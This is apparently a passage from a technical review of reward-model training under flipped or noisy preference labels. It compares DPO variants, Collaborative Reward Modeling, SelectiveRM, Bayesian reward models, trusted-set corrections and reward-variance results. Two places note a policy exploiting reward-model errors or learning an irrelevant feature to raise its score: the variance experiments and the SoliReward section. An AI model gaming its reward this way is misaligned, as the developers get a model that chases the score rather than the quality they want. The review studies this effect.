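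The language experiments trained policies directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 training pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Training loss | HH-RLHF, no flips (%) | HH-RLHF, 40% flips (%) | UltraFeedback, no flips (%) | UltraFeedback, 40% flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
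| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Flip-corrected DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

Flip-corrected DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss did better, and on UltraFeedback its lead over ordinary DPO grew from 3.0 points with no flipped labels to 5.2 points with 40% flipped. More than half of the 5.2-point lead was therefore present without any flipped labels. The researchers used ten random seeds in the evaluation, but only to vary the generated answers, so the results do not show how much separate training runs would differ.

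### Two models that select each other's data

Zhang and colleagues propose Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models at the same time. It needs an estimate, η, of the share of wrong labels.

1. At the start of each pass through the data, sort the pairs from the largest margin in the labelled direction to the smallest.
2. In each batch, let each model select the share 1−η of pairs with the largest such margins.
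3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected, using the ordinary loss.

A model that selected its own data would reinforce its own mistakes, as in self-training, but a second model that makes different mistakes can filter out some of the wrong labels. In the paper's comparison, selection by a peer model worked better than self-selection.

Suppose that 30% of labels are flipped and that each model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, with its mistakes independent of the flips. A model then agrees with 60% of the labels, and 12.5% of those labels are wrong. To fill its quota of 70%, it must also accept some labels it disagrees with. If it picks these at random, about 19% of the selected labels are wrong, and the ceiling on margins rises from 0.85 to 1.47.

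Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that margins widened. They plot the losses on clean and flipped labels and find a larger gap with their method than with ordinary training. Because ℓ(−m) exceeds ℓ(m) by exactly m, a larger average gap means a larger average margin in the correct direction. But selection can also make a model overconfident, because it removes genuine minority preferences along with mistakes.

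The paper reports a gain of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. The largest gain was for models trained on HH-RLHF, whose accuracy rose from 64.42% to 74.36%. The table gives the gain over ordinary training for all three datasets.

| Training data | Gain with no flips | Gain with 20% flips | Gain with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 11.1 points | 10.4 points | 9.9 points |
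| UltraFeedback | 2.9 points | 3.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Skywork-Reward | 2.3 points | 9.4 points | 8.8 points |

On HH-RLHF, the gain was largest without added flips, so the headline result does not separate resistance to added flips from other effects of the method. The method may have filtered errors already in the dataset, or the new training order may have helped for another reason. Most of the improvement without added flips came from Reasoning, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 82.3%, while Chat Hard fell slightly. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the gain was 4.3 points without added flips and 1.1 points at a flip rate of 40%. The other two datasets provide better evidence of resistance to noise because their gains were larger with added flips than without them.

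The sorting step may work against the selection step. If the batches follow the sorted order, the last batches in each pass contain the pairs whose labels disagree most with the models' predictions. At an estimated error rate of 40%, each model still selects 60% of every batch, including these last ones. Even so, the full method did better than versions without sorting or without peer selection.

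Selecting pairs this way requires training two models. The exact quota seems to matter little, since Zhang and colleagues report competitive results when each model keeps 70–90% of the data. Whatever the quota, this method will not remove errors that both models learn, such as a bias towards long answers.

The researchers also applied the method to policies trained directly with DPO, calculating the margins from each policy's probabilities. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to reference answers in 80% of helpfulness comparisons, 71% of harmlessness comparisons and 43% of summarisation comparisons. The figures for ordinary DPO were 70%, 61% and 29%. The method's advantage was 10 to 14 points with flipped labels and 1 to 8 points without them, so it grew with the noise in this test.

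### Leaving out labels that conflict with similar responses

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, compares responses with similar content to find wrong labels. It trains on labels for individual responses, such as safe or unsafe, rather than on preference pairs, so its scores do not have a free constant for each prompt.

The method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. One collection contains the labelled responses, and the other contains the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

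$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of the two responses, rᵢ is the label, and r̂ⱼ is the prediction. Here ℓ measures the disagreement between a label and a prediction. A match is cheap when the responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Suppose a safe answer is wrongly labelled unsafe, and the model predicts that all similar answers are safe. The label matches poorly with those predictions because they say "safe", and with predictions for unsafe answers because the content differs. Standard optimal transport would still have to match the label to a prediction, but SelectiveRM only has to match a share κ of the data, so it can leave out the labels that match worst and train on the rest. It repeats the matching as the model's predictions change.

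Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the error rate estimated by Cleanlab, the software they used for their dataset audit, so any mistake in that estimate makes κ wrong too. The method could also discard a correct label on an unusual response, such as an answer that resembles many good ones but contains one dangerous instruction. Their theorem bounds the true loss only on the responses the method keeps, so it does not guarantee accuracy on the rest.

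In the main test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model. They then measured its prediction error against clean test labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: squared error | SelectiveRM: squared error | Ordinary training: absolute error | SelectiveRM: absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.258 | 0.087 |
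| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.315 | 0.145 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.273 | 0.074 |

These errors also reflect the range of the models' predictions. When labels are 0 or 1, randomly flipping 20% of them pulls the best predictions into the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Predictions in that range have an absolute error of at least 0.2, and ordinary training produced a larger error on every dataset. A model that predicted only 0 or 1 would have equal squared and absolute errors. SelectiveRM's two errors are much closer together than those of ordinary training, which suggests that its predictions moved towards 0 and 1, reversing much of the compression caused by the noise.

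SelectiveRM improved only slightly on other noise-resistant methods, the best of which had squared errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 on the three datasets. Most of SelectiveRM's benefit came from leaving labels out. A version that left labels out without comparing embeddings had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

Pan and colleagues motivate their method mainly with instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error depends on the text, but they don't test it on such noise. Their experiments flip labels at fixed rates of up to 20%, and some use different rates for positive and negative labels. The researchers acknowledge that systematic errors could make the method fail. For example, if every long answer has an inflated label, the labels on similar long answers will agree with each other.

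### Sparse, non-negative scores

A Bayesian non-negative reward model changes how the network computes a score. In place of the usual linear layer, whose weights can be positive or negative, it converts the network's internal vector into a list of non-negative factors, θ, and then computes

$$r(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\Phi$$

where Φ contains a non-negative weight for each factor. The factors vary between responses, while the weights are the same for all of them. The model learns probability distributions for both instead of single values, and training minimises

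$$\ell(m)+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}_\theta+\mathrm{KL}_\Phi)$$

The KL terms measure how far the learned distributions move from initial assumptions that favour small values. The design encourages the model to explain each preference with a few factors and to give unhelpful factors a weight near zero. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate but must choose the penalty strength, η, which the paper sets to 0.00001.

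The table compares this model with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model after training on 40,000 pairs. "Held-out" means new pairs from the same source as the training data.

| Base model | Labels flipped | Held-out: ordinary (%) | Held-out: Bayesian (%) | RewardBench: ordinary (%) | RewardBench: Bayesian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0% | 68.8 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 25% | 66.0 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
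| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 74.5 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 71.2 | 74.6 | 67.5 | 80.6 |

The Bayesian model was more accurate in every comparison, but it was not always more resistant to flipped labels. With Gemma-2B, flipping 25% of the labels lowered the Bayesian model's RewardBench score by 4.9 points and the ordinary model's by 3.4. With Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary model lost 8.2 points while the Bayesian one gained 0.9. Held-out accuracy fell by similar amounts for both models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better reward model in general rather than from a specific defence against wrong labels.

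The effect on the output range is uncertain. Non-negative scores alone do not limit margins, because one score can be zero and the other arbitrarily large. The penalty discourages extreme factors, but its weight is very small, and the paper does not report margins for the models trained on flipped labels.

The model may help with at least one patterned error. On pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, down from 0.488 with ordinary training. This shows that the model relies less on length, but it does not show that the model resists labels that reward length, because the test included no labels flipped according to length.

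### Correction with a small trusted set

A small set of reliable labels can reveal errors that a single flip rate cannot describe. DeDPO, a 2026 method for training policies directly on preferences, follows this approach. The general form of such a correction, adapted from statistical estimation, is

$$\hat L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\tilde m_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(m_j)-\ell(\tilde m_j)\big]$$

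The first term is the average loss on N synthetic labels. The second uses n pairs that have both a synthetic and a trusted label to estimate how much the synthetic labels distort the loss, and subtracts that distortion. A tilde marks the margin in the direction of the synthetic label, and mⱼ is the margin in the direction of the trusted one.

If the trusted pairs are a random sample of the whole dataset, the correction is unbiased even when the synthetic errors follow a pattern. For example, a teacher that always favours long answers would make the same mistakes on the trusted pairs, and comparing its labels with the trusted ones would reveal them. If the developer collected trusted labels only for short factual questions, the correction could miss the teacher's errors on other kinds of prompts.

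This loss is unbiased, but its second term has no lower limit. The term is zero when the two labels agree and −mⱼ when they disagree. With 100,000 synthetic labels and 1,000 trusted ones, each disagreement counts as much as 100 synthetic labels. A flexible network could therefore lower its loss by memorising a few trusted pairs and giving them very large margins.

**Posterior label correction**, the idea behind PLC-DPO (2026), replaces each label with an estimate of the probability that it is right. With a known flip rate, Bayes' rule gives

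$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=m+\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, a label that contradicts a margin of 3 has a 17% chance of being right, compared with 80% for a label on a pair with a margin of zero. If the model alternates between updating these probabilities and training on them, it should ideally recover the true margin given plenty of data. As in self-training, the risk is that a confidently wrong model will treat correct labels as errors.

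**Meta-reweighting** adjusts each pair's weight to lower the loss on trusted data. Meta-reweighted preference optimization (2026) uses this method, as the Arena experiments did, but applies it to policies trained directly on preferences. Here too, the weights can overfit to a small trusted set.

### What each method assumes

The effects on margins in the table follow mainly from the formulas, since few of the experiments measured margins directly.

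| Method | What the developer must know or choose | Main assumption about errors | Effect on margins | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Smoothing strength α | None, but it does not correct them | Caps them | Reward models and policies |
| Flip-corrected loss | Exact flip rate | Equally likely on every pair | Restores them on average, with no limit on single pairs | Reward models and policies |
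| Symmetric loss | Nothing about the flip rate | Independent of content, with a rate below one half | Removes information about preference strength | Digit reward models and language policies |
| Collaborative Reward Modeling | Approximate error rate | The two models make different mistakes | Widens them | Reward models and policies |
| SelectiveRM | Approximate error rate | Wrong labels conflict with those on similar responses | Spreads predictions towards the extremes | Reward models for single responses |
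| Bayesian non-negative model | Penalty strength η | A few factors explain real preferences | Unclear | Reward models |
| Trusted-set correction, as in DeDPO | Trusted labels on a random sample | Errors in the sample represent the rest | Restores them on average, with no limit on single pairs | Policies |
| Posterior label correction, as in PLC-DPO | Flip rate or an estimate of it | The model's confidence is informative | Restores them if the model is right | Policies |
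| Meta-reweighting | Trusted pairs | The trusted pairs represent the intended use | Widens them if it finds the wrong labels | Policies |

The experiments described above tested the first six methods only against randomly chosen flips and errors already in the datasets. The one variation was in the SelectiveRM experiments, which used different rates for positive and negative labels. None of the six methods was tested against flips that depended on length, which did far more damage than random flips in the tests of GAPO.

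## What narrow or wrong rewards do to the trained policy

Whether range compression harms a policy depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, so compression that preserves the order does no damage. Reinforcement learning also uses the margins between scores. Narrow margins can slow training or keep the policy too close to its starting point. When the reward model scores a worse response well above a better one, training reinforces that mistake in the policy.

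### Choosing among finished answers

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model is optimal for best-of-N if it ranks all responses correctly, however close together its scores are. The better best-of-64 choices after West-of-N training must therefore have come from better rankings, not from a wider range of scores.

### Smaller scores act like a larger penalty

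In reinforcement learning, the policy π usually maximises its expected score minus a penalty for leaving the starting model, π_ref:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective is

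$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of response A against response B by e raised to their reward margin divided by β. At β = 1, a margin of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Randomly flipping 20% of the preference labels compresses that margin to 1.22, which multiplies the odds by only 3.4. If the starting model writes the two responses equally often, the best policy chooses A over B 95% of the time with the original margin and 77% of the time with the compressed one.

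This formula depends only on the ratio of score to β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. A developer can undo a uniform shrinkage exactly by scaling up the scores or lowering β. But label flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, and no single factor can undo that. The table uses a flip rate of 20% and a β of 0.41, which restores the effect of a true margin of 3.

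| True margin | Odds multiplied by, clean labels, β = 1 | With flips, β = 1 | With flips, β = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 403 | 4.0 | 30 |

With the lower β, the policy overreacts to slight differences in quality and still underreacts to very large ones. A developer who knows the flip rate could instead convert each fitted margin back to the true one, but near the ceiling, a small error in the fitted margin produces a much larger error in the converted one. For example, fitted margins of 1.30 and 1.35 correspond to true margins of 3.7 and 4.6.

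Rescaling also cannot restore distinctions that the reward model never learned. Multiplying the collapsed scores from the earlier example (0.04, 0.06 and 0.05) by 50 gives 2, 3 and 2.5. This widens the range, but the best answer still has the lowest score.

Lowering β also strengthens the effect of wrong margins. In the earlier example with one clean label for every three pseudo-labels, the teacher's systematic errors gave 30% of pairs a margin of −1.16. Training multiplies the odds of the worse response in those pairs by 3.2 at β = 1 and by 10 at β = 0.5. Random flips at the same rate gave every pair a margin of 1.09, so the policy would move less but always in the right direction.

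### Low reward variance slows learning

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end, but developers usually stop long before that. Razin and colleagues study how quickly the policy improves, which depends on the reward variance. This is the variance of the scores across the responses that a particular policy writes to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

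Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. The variance is half the average squared difference between their scores, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels.

If a policy can write only two responses and writes A with probability p, training pushes up the log-odds of A with a strength of p(1−p) times the reward margin between them. When p is 0.5, the strength is 0.75 for a margin of 3 and about 0.3 for a margin of 1.22. When p is 0.01, a margin of 3 gives a strength of only 0.03, because the policy rarely writes A. A reward model can therefore separate responses well on a benchmark and still provide a weak training signal if the policy rarely writes those responses.

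Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The bound on minimum training time applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own scores, and it holds even when the reward model ranks responses perfectly. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly afterwards. Shrinking every margin from 3 to 1.22 raises the minimum time by a factor of 1.8, and shrinking all scores a thousandfold raises it by a factor of 100. Actual training may slow down more. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from sampled responses.

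A second theorem shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives the responses nearly equal scores. It also shows that a model that gets almost every pair wrong can make training fast, if it scores one excellent response far above the rest. The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. Razin and colleagues also show that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models make training fast and others make it slow, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is unimportant.

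### What the variance experiments measured

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of prompts for which the responses came from the policy. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

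| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

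Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and could fall, because the policy began to exploit their errors.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from at most seven reward models, and the deliberately shrunken one, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, helps make the correlation with accuracy negative. The researchers note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

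Before training, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This cancels any uniform compression of the scores, so the experiment does not test its effect. After this scaling, a variance of 0.630 means that about 63% of the total variance is between responses to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts. The true reward's value was low because most of its variance was between prompts, which cannot help a policy choose a response.

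The shrunken reward also differs from the result of label flips. It gives the policy almost no signal on half of the prompts and a normal signal on the others. Flipping 20% of labels compresses the margins on every prompt, but it shrinks even a margin of 6 only about fourfold. Razin and colleagues say that other shrinkage factors and shares of prompts produced similar trends, but they don't give results for shrinkage this mild.

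Multiplying the rewards did not change the trends. When reward variance is low, random variation in the sampled responses can dominate the estimated gradient, and larger rewards amplify that variation along with the signal. Sampling more responses per prompt or training the reward model to produce wider margins might help.

In a further experiment with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on which language model it trained. One of them, with a RewardBench score of only 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Policy comparisons alone, such as the win rates for MARS, cannot show whether a better reward model helped through its variance or its accuracy.

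*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading the scores further apart during training. For each prompt, the method adjusts the scores of a group of sampled responses to maximise their variance without changing their average or order. If the adjusted scores must also stay within the original bounds, the solution needs at most three distinct values, with most responses at the top or the bottom. Good and bad responses would then be further apart, but many differences among the good ones would disappear. Any ranking errors near the dividing line would become larger.

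### Which response should DPO reject?

Developers also use reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. They sample several responses from the policy, mark the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train on the pair. The DPO loss uses the policy's own probabilities, so the reward model's scores affect training only by determining which responses are marked preferred and rejected.

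Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this method can get worse as the number of samples per prompt grows. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs scored by ArmoRM and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find a better rule, they drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They then trained policies on pairs from different points in this distribution. The table gives adjusted win rates when the preferred response was always the highest-scoring one.

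| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| μ − σ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| μ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| μ + σ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Rejecting the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. It beat rejecting the lowest-scoring response by 0.7 to 5 percentage points. Pairs with close scores did worst, which fits the earlier observation that an uncertain comparison gives little information when a model supplies the label.

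The exact reward of the rejected response may matter less than avoiding the extreme. For the Llama instruct model, rejected responses with rewards anywhere between μ − 2σ and μ gave nearly the same result. Xiao and colleagues also propose a rule that needs less computation, in which the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random samples and the preferred response is the highest-scoring of all the samples. They describe this as an approximation to μ − 2σ, but the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Results under this rule still improved in most cases as the total number of samples rose from 5 to 200.

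Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of preference pairs that use the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one to overfitting. Those pairs had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best policies. They argue that when the score gap is very wide, the policy has little more to learn from the pair. That argument is incomplete, because the margin in the DPO loss comes from the policy's probabilities, not the reward model's scores. Another possibility is that the lowest-scoring responses are unusual failures, such as garbled text, which the policy can learn to avoid without improving its ordinary answers.

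Compressing all the scores by the same factor would not change these choices, because the mean and standard deviation would shrink by that factor too. The finding doesn't contradict West-of-N, where best-and-worst pairs helped train a separate reward model and the main concern was labeling them correctly.

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026), a method for DPO, takes the opposite approach and widens the margins directly. It removes pairs whose margin starts negative and falls further during a trial training run, mixes large and small margins in each batch, and adds a loss that pushes up margins below the median. Adjusted win rates rose by an average of 3.4% on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers justify the wider margins with the theory of reward variance, because when two responses are equally likely, their rewards have a variance of a quarter of the squared margin. But that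 theory concerns reinforcement learning on sampled responses, and DPO trains on fixed pairs. The extra loss also widens the margin on any mislabelled pair that the filter misses.

### Narrowing the scores on purpose

A narrower range of rewards can improve a policy if it removes differences that the policy should not pursue. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model for generated videos from human pass-or-fail labels. Ordinary training on pairs of one passing and one failing video separates the two groups, but it does not limit the differences in score among passing videos. The reward model may then give a few passing videos very high scores for some irrelevant feature, and the video generator can learn to produce that feature instead of better videos.

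To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos labelled as ties and applied the tie loss described earlier, which pushes the margin in each pair towards zero. They did not add ties between failing videos, because one failure can be much worse than another. The tie pairs concentrated the scores of good videos near the top of the range.

The researchers then trained a video generator, HunyuanVideo, on the scores from each reward model. They used VBench2 to measure how realistic the people in its videos looked and a separate model to measure motion quality. They also tested a version with an additional loss that trains the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail.

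| Training of the reward model | Accuracy | Average margin | VBench2 | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail pairs | 77.6% | Not given | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass-fail pairs and ties | 78.3–78.5% | 3.72 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Pass-fail pairs, ties and classification loss | 78.3% | 2.97 | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The generator scored 0.843 and −0.098 before this training. Adding ties improved both measures with little change in the reward model's accuracy. Adding the classification loss also left accuracy almost unchanged, but it narrowed the margin by 20% and made the generator worse. Lian and colleagues conclude that the reward model needs a large margin as well as high accuracy.

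The size of the margin is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The generator's training algorithm, a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a group of samples. Shrinking every score by 20% leaves the advantages exactly the same. The tie pairs and the classification loss must therefore have changed the ranking or the relative spacing of the scores.

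For example, suppose a group contains three failing videos with a score of −2, four passing ones with a score of 1, and a fifth passing video with a score of 5 because of an irrelevant feature. The fifth video has an advantage of 2.07, and the other four have 0.28 each. If tie pairs lower the fifth video's score to 1.5, its advantage falls to 1.04 and the others' rise to 0.70. The generator then learns more from what the passing videos have in common and less from the irrelevant feature.

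Lian and colleagues also observed harmful clustering of scores that wrong labels did not cause. When they replaced their network's output layers with an ordinary linear layer, scores for how well videos matched their prompts gathered at a few values. Many good and bad videos had identical scores, which counted as errors. Accuracy on videos from other generators was 31.9%, compared with 60.3% for their own design.

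A narrower range of reward scores can protect a policy from irrelevant differences if it comes from scoring equally good responses more alike. It removes the signal the policy needs if good and bad responses get similar scores. The standard deviation of all scores cannot distinguish these two cases, but measuring the margins among good responses separately from those between good and bad ones can.
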